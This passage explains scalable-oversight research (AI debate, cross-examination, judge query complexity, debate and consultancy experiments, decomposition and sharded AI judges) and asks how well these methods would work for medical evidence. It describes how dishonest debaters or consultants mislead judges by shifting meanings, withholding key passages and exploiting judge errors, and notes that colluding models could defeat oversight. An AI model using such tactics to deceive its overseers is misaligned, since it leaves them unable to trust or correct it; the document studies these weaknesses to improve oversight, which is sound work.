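Halving takes several rounds, and Alice can decide where to put the false counts as she goes. Cross-examination makes her commit to everything at the start. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which one debater writes out a computation with all its intermediate steps. The other debater points to a single place where the computation goes wrong, and the judge checks only that place.

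For the 64 trials, Alice would write "yes" or "no" for each trial and a running total after each entry, ending at 41. If 41 is wrong, at least one entry or addition must be wrong, and Bob gives the position of one error. If he points to the entry for trial 48, the judge reads that trial. If he points to an addition, the judge checks a sum such as 30 + 1 = 31. This takes one exchange instead of six rounds, and the judge does almost the same amount of work whether Alice has written two pages or two thousand.

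Barnes and colleagues had used the word slightly differently, to mean that a debater questions separate copies of the opponent that cannot communicate with each other. They introduced this because dishonest debaters in their physics debates kept changing what their words meant. Suppose Alice argues that the drug helped patients in trial 48, and that doctors should prescribe a drug that helps patients. If Bob disputes the first statement, she says "helped" means better blood test results. If he disputes the second, she says it means longer survival. Neither meaning makes both statements true, but the judge may not notice.

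With cross-examination, Bob asks copies of Alice from the beginning of the debate what "helped" means. These copies don't know which statement he will attack. If they all give the same meaning, Bob attacks the statement that is false under it. If they give different meanings, he shows the judge the contradiction.

Questioning a debater who has no memory of the earlier messages is easy with language models, but people can only approximate it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that one can question the same model with those messages removed from its context. In theory, this extra questioning extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer could check in exponential time.

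### How many bits does the judge have to read?

*Debate is efficient with your time*, which appeared in February 2026, introduces debate query complexity (DQC), the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate about a problem correctly. Let f be a function that gives a yes or no for every input of n bits. The judge reads at most ℓ bits from the input and the debaters' messages, choosing each one based on those already read. Whichever answer is correct, the debater defending it must be able to force the right verdict against any opponent. DQC(f) is the smallest ℓ for which such a debate exists. The length of the messages doesn't count, so the debaters can write far more than the judge reads.

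The main upper bound depends on the size of a circuit that computes f. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which produces one bit from two others by a fixed rule such as AND or OR. The bound is

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

and the proof is a cross-examination:

1. Alice, who claims that the answer is 0, writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final gate, he can name that one instead.
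3. The judge reads Bob's message. It takes log₂(number of gates) bits, because that is how many are needed to give every gate its own number.
4. The judge reads three more bits: the output of the named gate and its two inputs. If an input comes from the original evidence, the judge looks it up there.
5. Bob wins if the three bits break the gate's rule, or if he has named the final gate and its output is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

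If the true answer is 1, Alice must fill in at least one gate incorrectly to end with 0. If the true answer is 0, she can fill in every gate correctly, and Bob has no error to point to. A computation of about a million steps (2²⁰ gates) needs 20 + 3 = 23 bits, and one of about a billion needs 33.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) also describe a debate that resembles halving, in which the debaters trace a path from the final gate back to one input. The judge reads the whole path, which takes one more bit than the depth of the circuit. For a circuit with a million gates in a thousand layers, the judge would read 1,001 bits instead of 23.

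If the answer depends on every one of the n input bits, no debate can reduce the number of bits the judge must read much below log₂ n. Each bit the judge reads has two possible values, so the number of positions the judge might read next at most doubles with every bit. Across all possible debates, a judge who reads ℓ bits can therefore inspect fewer than 2^ℓ different positions. These must include all n input bits, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n, which is about 20 for a million input bits. A judge who chooses positions at random, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, still needs to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

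The central theorem is that a judge who reads O(log n) bits, meaning at most some constant times log n, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of added advice, which may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. To show that every problem in the class needs so few bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from an ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge. Alice then writes out every step of that judge's reasoning about the debate, and Bob points to one step. The new judge checks only that step, and looks at the original debate only if the step uses a bit from it. Conversely, a judge who reads so few bits can reach only polynomially many positions, so the advice can be a polynomial-size table describing everything the judge might do.

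They conclude that the judge needs only about 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. This is somewhat optimistic, because the constant factor matters. If the circuit has n³ gates for n input bits, the bound for a million input bits is about 63 queries. A judge could still read 63 bits in less than a minute.

The idea of a judge who reads almost none of the debate dates to 1990s complexity theory. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagine a voter who is too busy to follow two candidates and samples a few sound bites at random. They proved that, with the right debate format, a judge can decide any PSPACE problem with high probability by flipping O(log n) coins and reading a constant number of bits of the debate. The debaters must write in a highly redundant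 code, so that a false argument differs from every acceptable one in many places and a few random checks will probably find a difference.

A constant is less than log₂ n, but the two results count different things. The 1995 paper limits how much of the debate the judge reads, but not how much of the question. Debate query complexity also counts what the judge reads of the input, so it is the better measure when the input is a patient record or a research literature. The proof of the older result also uses the PCP theorem, according to which a suitably encoded proof can be checked by reading a few randomly chosen bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) note that this theorem fails for computations that consult a black box, such as a person's judgment, which is another reason to doubt that the older result applies to clinical evidence.

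### Do the assumptions hold in medicine?

The assumption of unlimited computing power matters least for a count of trials, since an AI system can score all 64 without unusual ability. Training is the larger difficulty, because the theorems show that an honest debater has a winning strategy but not that a system will learn it. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems in which two opposed debaters never learn to give the right answers, while two cooperating debaters learn to do so after a constant number of mistakes. The problems are artificial, and nobody has shown that medical questions resemble them.

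Cross-examination also assumes an exact rule for each step. In the case of the 84-year-old woman with a suspected clot in the lung, Alice could combine the D-dimer test's sensitivity at one cut-off with its specificity at the other. Both percentages would come from the same review, and her arithmetic could be correct. Bob can win by pointing to a single step only if the rules require both figures to come from the same cut-off, and whoever wrote the rules had to think of that in advance. The PSPACE/poly theorem is even more demanding, because Alice has to write out the judge's own reasoning gate by gate, which no one can do for a physician.

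The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues deals with this by treating human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. Their example is a meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps college students learn, under a plan that excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of opinion, so when Alice excludes a study, she also predicts what share of human raters would agree with her, such as three quarters. If Bob objects, the raters answer the question, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction.

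This turns a vague step into one that a judge can check, but it takes many human judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the number as constant because it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. In their published protocol, even if the final answer shifts no more than the raters' opinions do, the judge must compare the prediction with the raters' verdict to within 1/600. The formula for the number of ratings then gives 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million. Proofs like this rarely aim for small constants, and a practical version would surely use far fewer ratings, but its guarantee would be weaker. The protocol also rewards Alice for predicting the raters, so if most of them see a flaw that isn't there, she wins by agreeing with them.

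Bits are also a poor measure of a physician's time. The number 48 takes six bits to write, and the judge reads it in a second. Whether trial 48 favours the drug is only one bit, but it could take an hour to decide. A 5,000-word trial report contains roughly 30,000 characters, or 240,000 bits in a standard encoding. The debaters can sometimes keep narrowing the dispute within the report until they reach one number in one table. They can't do this if they disagree about whether the trial was well run, because that depends on several parts of the report and on what it omits. Counting clinical judgments makes more sense, and halving still reduces 64 of them to one.

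The assumption that fits medicine worst is probably that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a judge with 95 percent accuracy would misread 3 of the 64 trials. If the judge read all 64, the count would be off by at most three. In a debate, a dishonest Bob who knows which trials the judge misreads can dispute whichever half contains one of them. Even if Alice gives the true count every time, the debate ends at a trial the judge misreads, and she always loses. The judge's average accuracy therefore matters much less than whether Bob can find the trials the judge misreads. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges, which helps if the judges misread different trials, but not if they all learned the same mistaken rule in medical school.

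Wrong verdicts can also do lasting damage in training. In ordinary online learning, where a system receives the correct answer after each prediction, k wrong answers from the teacher cause only a little more than k mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues proved that with debate, for some problems, a system that would make d mistakes with a perfect judge makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes when k verdicts are wrong. With d = 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could lead to about a thousand mistakes.

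Repeating the check for each part of a diagnosis raises the risk of rejecting a correct one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that a check that takes little computation for an algorithm can be hard for a person, and that every additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail. The decision not to scan the 84-year-old woman rested on five claims. If a separate debate settled each claim, and the judge was right 95 percent of the time, a correct decision would survive all five debates only about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵).

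## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the source

Researchers designed debate for AI systems that reason better than the judge. In 2018 hardly any such systems existed outside board games, so Irving and colleagues instead proposed giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see and limiting how much of it they can reveal. The debaters then know more than the judge, even if they don't reason any better. Much of the evidence that debate works comes from experiments of this kind, in which the hidden source has usually been a picture or a short story.

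### What a useful experiment needs

The full list of requirements in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* has nine items, of which the last two are desirable rather than essential.

1. The experimenters know the true answer.
2. The false answer is plausible.
3. The debaters know more than the judge.
4. A full argument for the answer is longer than the debate allows.
5. The judge can check some of the facts.
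6. Nothing gives the liar away, such as tone of voice or a long pause.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for statistically significant results.
8. The task tests a known bias, such as racial prejudice.
9. The task resembles the work people will want AI systems to do.

A full argument has to be longer than the debate because otherwise one debater could write out a complete proof, and the judge could check it without hearing from the other side.

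Some of these requirements conflict. If a question is clear enough for the experimenters to be sure of the answer, the judge may be able to guess it. Realistic questions often need expert debaters, who are scarce and expensive. Artificial tasks are easier to set up but can favour honesty by accident. In the game with a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. The liar would have to invent consistent details quickly, while the honest player could just describe the photograph. An AI liar might find that easy, so an experiment with people could overstate the advantage of honesty in debates between AIs.

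Irving and Askell also tried a few informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, a layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never realised what the misunderstanding was. In the next, they let a judge ask questions during the debate, then showed the finished transcript to other laypeople.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

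The first experiment with AI systems in every role used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. Two debaters then saw the whole image and claimed different digits. They took turns revealing one bright pixel at a time until four or six were showing, and the judge chose the digit that seemed more likely. Neither debater could fake a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones. The debaters were search programs rather than trained models, and they tried out 10,000 continuations on the judge before each move.

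| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar can change the lie, the judge considers all ten digits, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one. Suppose the image shows a 5. The liar can steer the judge toward an 8, then switch to a 3 if the honest debater reveals a pixel that doesn't fit an 8. The honest debater has to rule out nine digits with only two or three pixels. If the liar has committed to an 8, the honest debater only needs pixels that distinguish a 5 from an 8. To keep this from being too easy, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any lie succeeded. Commitment still added 14.5 points with six pixels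 and 25.5 points with four.

The same rule would probably help in a medical debate. If a debater only has to argue that a patient does not have a pulmonary embolism, they can suggest pneumonia in one reply and heart failure in the next. Requiring them to name one alternative diagnosis at the start means that every later claim has to fit that disease.

Most of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, for example a 5 as an 8. This is probably because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels. To show that a 5 is not an 8, the honest debater would have to reveal a dark pixel where an 8 has a stroke. Debates about texts have a similar weakness, because a debater cannot use a quote to show that something is missing from the text.

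### Short debates about long stories

Later experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with one to three passages from the story. The researchers then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. The workers could look at the story during that time, but had too little time to read all of it.

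Workers who had only the story did worst, those who also had the passages and the arguments did better, and those who had the story and the passages but no arguments did best. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments, but these workers were no less accurate than the others.

One possible explanation was that the writers had argued independently, so nobody had answered the other side. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers kept the better half of 32 judges from a pilot study, gave them up to five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. Judges with the story and the passages were right 74.8 percent of the time and wrong 17.5 percent. When they also had arguments and counter-arguments, they were right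 72.2 percent of the time and wrong 20.7 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers rewarded abstaining more, the share of wrong answers was almost the same with the arguments (13.3 percent) as without them (13.7 percent).

Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, because reviewers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. But the comparison was demanding, because judges in the comparison group already had the passages that writers on both sides had chosen. The experiments therefore measured only what the arguments added to those passages.

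### Hiding the story completely

Two later studies kept the stories but hid the full text from the judge. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The judge saw only the debaters' statements and quotations, and could end the debate after any round. The researchers collected 413 debates and consultancies, some with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters.

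Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters throughout. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. In the main human experiment, 21 people made 953 judgments about 47 questions. Other language models also served as judges.

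| Debaters and judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Reader with the full story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | – | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | – | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 Turbo judged by people (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (earlier study) |
| GPT-4 Turbo judged by models (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

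With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by 10 points, which is just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy in June 2023, after four months of debates, and the participants changed over time. An average debate revealed only 3.5 percent of the story to the judge, about 970 characters or 160 words. The same number of words would be about 0.3 percent of the median emergency patient's record in 2022. Michael and colleagues consider this promising for much larger bodies of knowledge, but that depends on whether the decisive passages stay as short when the source grows.

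Debate gave no benefit with GPT-4 in 2023, partly because the model was bad at both quoting and lying. It quoted less than half as much as the human debaters, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40 percent of the time, but judges of GPT-4 consultancies were more accurate when the consultant was lying (87 percent) than when it was honest (74 percent).

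Khan and colleagues got better results with a newer model and the selection step. They also compared debaters of different strengths, measuring persuasiveness by how often a debater won, regardless of which side it argued. The judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. The debate result matters for training because developers can reward a model for winning even when they don't know the right answers. But choosing the best of 16 arguments is much weaker pressure than training, and a trained debater might discover tricks that never appear among 16 samples.

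The judges' confidence was only partly reliable. In Khan and colleagues' debates without questions from the judge, dropping judgments made with less than 75 percent confidence left 65 percent of the questions, and judges were right on 94 percent of those. Combining up to six people's judgments on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, though, judges who were at least 95 percent confident were right only 88 percent of the time.

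### Do the arguments help, or only the quotations?

Both research teams reviewed the cases that judges got wrong. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater failed to use an important passage, which happened in 46 percent of the mistaken debates in Michael and colleagues' study and 67 percent in Khan and colleagues'. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge couldn't get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence (52 and 74 percent, respectively). A judge who asks for contrary evidence and receives none can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists.

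Judges also made mistakes. In a quarter of the human debates they judged incorrectly, they decided after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether they could ask questions or only read a finished transcript.

Khan and colleagues also tested quotations and arguments separately, with a model as judge. The judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. This agrees with the two studies by Parrish and colleagues, in which passages helped people and arguments did not. Arguing seems to help a dishonest debater explain away passages that would otherwise lead the judge to the right answer.

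An opponent still helps, probably by changing which passages the judge sees. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants quoted more new text per round than two human debaters combined (402 characters against 362), yet judges were less accurate with consultants than with debaters. A dishonest consultant can fill the whole quotation allowance with passages that favour the wrong answer, whereas in a debate the opponent chooses half the passages.

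### What happens when the judge can see everything?

Khan and colleagues chose to hide stories from the judge after debate had failed in other settings. When GPT-4 both debated and judged questions from ten standard benchmarks, with nothing hidden, debate beat simpler methods on only one. GPT-4's debates also did not improve the answers of Claude 2, a weaker judge. The researchers suggest that a judge with relevant knowledge can ignore the debate, and that models trained to be honest tend to concede when assigned a false answer to defend. They chose the hidden-story design partly because debate works in it, so debate's success there is weaker evidence that it works in general.

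Kenton and colleagues tested this more widely in 2024, on nine tasks with 128 questions each, using about five million model calls. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same material as the debaters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

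When the article was hidden, judges did better with debate than with consultancy or answering alone, except for the weakest judge, which did no better with debate than alone. Every judge did best when it could read the article, so reading the source is better than hearing a debate about it if the source is short enough for the judge to read. When the source is too large, the relevant comparison is between debate and the judge answering alone.

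On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. With debate, GPT-3.5 became slightly more accurate as a judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate when judging debates between copies of itself.

On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy, in which a single adviser picks the side it believes, than with debate. The adviser chose the right answer 88 percent of the time. However, judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right, and they noticed wrong choices much more often when an opponent challenged the adviser. Which method is better depends on how serious a missed error would be, and missing a diagnosis such as pulmonary embolism can be fatal.

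Kenton and colleagues also doubt that the QuALITY stories test the central idea of debate. Judges do no better after three rounds than after one, so having debaters point out each other's mistakes may help little. These models are all old now, and some of their weaknesses as debaters and judges have probably disappeared, but the questions about the design of the experiments remain.

### Recent work without a hidden source

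In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the ability gap between the judge and the debaters grows. They used Elo ratings, which predict chess results from the difference between two players' scores. They gave each model one rating for general ability and separate ratings for judging and debating. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but not stronger debaters. Results were similar on QuALITY, a reading task, but on another reading task neither skill changed much with general ability.

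That pattern favours the judge, but oversight still often fails when the gap is large. When the overseen system is 400 points ahead in general ability, enough to win ten games out of eleven, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7 percent of the time, even with intermediate models that each oversee a slightly stronger one. Debate did far better than the three other oversight games they studied, which succeeded 9 to 14 percent of the time, but a judge who guesses between two answers is also right half the time. The success rate falls further as the overseen systems get stronger. The estimate assumes that the two debaters oppose each other and don't cooperate to deceive the judge.

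*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) reports a more encouraging experiment in which the judge sees both the problem and the proposed solution. One model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. No model has to defend an assigned answer, so the single adviser in the comparison doesn't have to lie. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions.

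The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. This is still a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, so one good critique was as useful as a full debate.

A critic that has read a large body of evidence will usually know more than a judge who hasn't, but its claims are difficult for the judge to check. A judge can run a critic's counterexample through a short program, but can't easily check a claim about what most of a thousand trials found.

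Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that hiding the reference material from the judge creates an artificial barrier, and that a lack of information is a poor stand-in for a lack of ability. A judge who has all the facts can still fall for an argument that is too sophisticated to follow. They propose that two AI advisers who disagree work together to find the point their disagreement depends on, and that either may adopt the other's answer. On difficult questions that mostly require expert knowledge, judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with standard debate. Since the advisers start with two different answers, at least one of them correct, standard debate did about as well as picking one at random.

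This is strong evidence that debate does little to help a judge who lacks expertise, at least without training the debaters. It is weaker evidence for Jiang and colleagues' alternative, because they assume the advisers are honest. They acknowledge that their method is as vulnerable as debate to a deceptive model. The judge gets no warning if both advisers settle on the same wrong answer.

Like Kenton and colleagues' objection, this one is weaker when the judge simply has too much to read. But hidden-story experiments restrict the judge more than a hospital restricts a physician, who can open any page of the patient's record, search for a word or look up a blood result. The people in Parrish and colleagues' experiments, who had the whole story but only 90 seconds or five minutes, were closer to the physician's position, and the arguments did not help them.

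### How a story differs from a medical literature

In all the story experiments, the honest debater could read the entire source, which was only about 5,000 words long, and still often missed the passage that would have won the debate. When the source is a medical literature, both debaters may miss relevant studies. Today's models search far better than GPT-4 did, but a medical literature is also far larger than a story.

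The story experiments did not test whether a judge can weigh conflicting studies. A story's single author decides what is true in it and usually leaves a reading that reconciles the passages, even if characters lie. Medical literature comes from thousands of authors who studied different patients with different methods. One trial may report that a drug prevents strokes and another that it doesn't, and both debaters can quote their trial accurately. The judge then has to decide which trial to trust, or how much weight to give each.

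The researchers also removed most questions on which careful readers disagreed. Khan and colleagues used a question only if every reader without a time limit chose the official answer and considered the question unambiguous. Even after similar filtering, Michael and colleagues' debaters rated 10 percent of the official answers as arguable and another 3 percent as probably or definitely wrong. In medicine, doctors often most need help with the disputed questions. Such a filter would exclude, for example, the question of how many missed clots are acceptable in patients over 80.

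Judges who are asked about a story they haven't read rarely have an opinion about the answer in advance. In 91 percent of Michael and colleagues' sessions, the judge began with a probability between 45 and 55 percent for each answer. A physician who has examined the patient may start out 90 percent sure of a diagnosis, and the experiments don't show whether a debate could change that physician's mind if the diagnosis were wrong.

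A few lines are usually enough to settle a question about a story. Judges had more trouble when a few lines were not enough. In 26 percent of the debates that judges got wrong in the study by Khan and colleagues, the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations. Khan and colleagues list quoting published literature in a scientific debate as an open problem.

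## Dividing the reading into parts

With decomposition, many readers each take a small part of the evidence, and the judge sees only their answers. The readers can be people or AI models. The procedure is a loop:

1. Split the question or the text into parts.
2. If a part is small enough for one reader, that reader answers it. If not, split it again.
3. Combine the answers to the parts into an answer to the whole.

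A judge who wants to know how many of 64 trials favour a drug could have 64 readers score one trial each, then add up the scores. A debate about the count could repeatedly halve the set of trials in dispute until the judge has only one to read, but this works only if the opponent knows which trials the other side has miscounted. Decomposition doesn't need such an opponent, but someone has to read all 64 trials.

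The reading can be divided by splitting either the text or the question. Readers who each get a slice of a patient's record will together cover every line, but they may not know which lines are important. A doctor can instead split "Can this woman go home without a scan?" into smaller questions, such as "Does she take blood thinners?" The readers then know what to look for, but they will probably miss anything the doctor didn't think to ask about.

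### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification, a way to train AI systems by decomposition. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly.

At first the system answers at random, so the person can answer only the questions that need no help. The system learns to answer those. The person can then use it to answer slightly harder questions, and the system learns to answer those too.

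The person doesn't have to see the whole source. If the question is about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, the person can look at small parts as needed and keep splitting the question, in the hope that each remaining question eventually depends on a single isolated fact.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The systems learned almost as quickly as systems trained directly on correct answers, and they needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, rather than tens of millions of correct answers. But a program written by hand did the splitting in place of a person, and the researchers acknowledge that these experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

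Another drawback is that the method's training keeps only the final answers, so a judge who doubts the finished system's answer has no subanswers to inspect.

### Judges who see only one step

Ought, a research organisation, studied whether people can divide difficult thinking into small pieces and supervise the pieces without knowing the big picture. Ought (2018) called this factored cognition. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes an early version, in which a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to supervise experts who had read an entire album review.

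Ought (2020) then ran an experiment with 49 film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. For each review, an expert wrote a claim that was at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and the subclaims with quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Other participants then judged single steps, such as whether some quotations supported a subclaim, without seeing the rest. A claim counted as true only if every step passed.

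People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but it rejected the other 14 true claims. The researchers chose the pass mark after seeing the data, to keep false acceptances rare. With another plausible pass mark, only 60 percent of the accepted claims were true. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' ratings.

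Ought examined nine false claims that had passed and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim connected the excitement to the politics. The opposing expert could reply only by quoting the review, and couldn't use a quotation to show that this connection was missing.

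These reviews were about a page long, so we can learn little from the experiment about large bodies of evidence. It does show that a small step can still be hard to judge.

### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied decomposition to whole novels. They trained a version of GPT-3 on books that averaged over 100,000 words, although the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into chunks, and the model summarised each chunk, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Each level shortened the text by a factor of 5 to 10.

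People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. They checked each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree, which was either a chunk of the book or a set of earlier summaries, so they didn't have to read the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much without decomposition.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and just over 15 percent scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than summaries by people. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so these scores are out of date.

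A more lasting finding is that the summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any single step. If a low-level summary contains a mistake, the next summary can repeat it and still earn full marks, because the rater sees only the mistaken version. A reader who suspects a statement is wrong can trace it back down the tree to the original page, but this doesn't help much with an important fact that an early summary left out.

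### Questions about clinical trials

Ought later used decomposition to read medical research. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) worked on Elicit, Ought's AI research assistant, which answers questions about scientific papers. They chose questions that help with a risk-of-bias assessment, a structured check of whether a trial's methods could have distorted its result. For example, a comparison with a placebo is usually stronger evidence than a comparison with no treatment. It also matters whether participants followed the treatment, since a drug may seem weak if few of them took it.

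Elicit's original method ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and gave only the top one to a language model. When asked whether a trial had used a placebo, it was wrong about 14 of 48 trials. All 14 trials had used one, and in every case the ranking had missed the paragraph with the clearest statement of this.

Reppert and colleagues replaced this with a program that applies the question to every paragraph and combines the answers. The program also imitates how a person might reason, by listing the groups in the trial, looking for one that seems to be a placebo group, and checking whether participants could tell which group they were in. Accuracy rose to 98 percent, almost entirely because of the paragraph-by-paragraph answers. The steps that imitate human reasoning contributed little because whenever they identified a likely placebo group, they also found that participants might have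 known their group, so the answer was "unclear".

| Task | Answers tested | Original method | Final method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group follow the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
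| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

For the last four tasks, the program kept every paragraph that seemed to contain part of the answer. The model then answered from all of them together, guided by worked examples from experts. Reppert and colleagues developed this approach on clinical trials, and it also worked on papers from another field.

Some of these improvements are less impressive than they look. A search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" answered the first question correctly 94 percent of the time, though it described the placebo correctly in only 10 percent of cases. For the question about following the treatment, the papers gave no information on 79 of the 135 groups. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would therefore have scored about 59 percent, better than the original method and 11 points below the final one.

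The researchers also had the correct answers while they developed the programs, so they could tell when a program failed, find the step that went wrong and fix it. Someone overseeing an AI system's answer to a new question can inspect the steps too, but doesn't know in advance whether the answer is wrong.

### Dividing the questions and keeping the evidence whole

The model in that study was from 2022, and today's models can easily read an entire trial report. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (August 2026), Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi tested whether these models still benefit from dividing the work. They gave AI judges a long document and a list of criteria, and measured how often the judges' verdicts matched those of experts. In their method, sharding, every judge sees the whole document but decides on only some of the criteria.

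They compared four arrangements. In the table, K is the number of criteria, S is the number of separate calls to the model, and B is the basic budget for one call.

| Arrangement | Calls | Criteria per call | Total budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single judge | 1 | K | B |
| Single judge with full budget | 1 | K | S × B |
| Pooled opinions | S | K | S × B |
| Sharded | S | K/S | S × B |

The full-budget judge is the most important control. If sharding helped only because it used more computation, a single judge with the same total budget should do equally well.

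Akinwande and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose experts mark 90 percent of criteria as met and a judge marks all of them as met. They agree on 90 percent of the criteria, but the agreement expected by chance is also 90 percent, so kappa is 0.

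The largest difference came from a test in which the judges graded an AI system's attempt to reproduce a research paper. With 116 criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 reached a kappa of 0.789 when sharded and 0.604 as a single judge. The single judge did no better with the full budget, scoring 0.598. If the experts and the judge had each marked half the criteria as met, sharding would have reduced the number of disagreements from about 23 to about 12.

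The budgets in that test weren't equal, though. The full-budget judge could write at most 8,000 tokens, while the 116 separate calls had a limit of 1,500 each, or 174,000 in total. The separate calls probably used little of this, because they only had to return a yes or no. On legal documents, with up to 20 criteria each, the advantage over the full-budget judge was much smaller (0.655 against 0.628).

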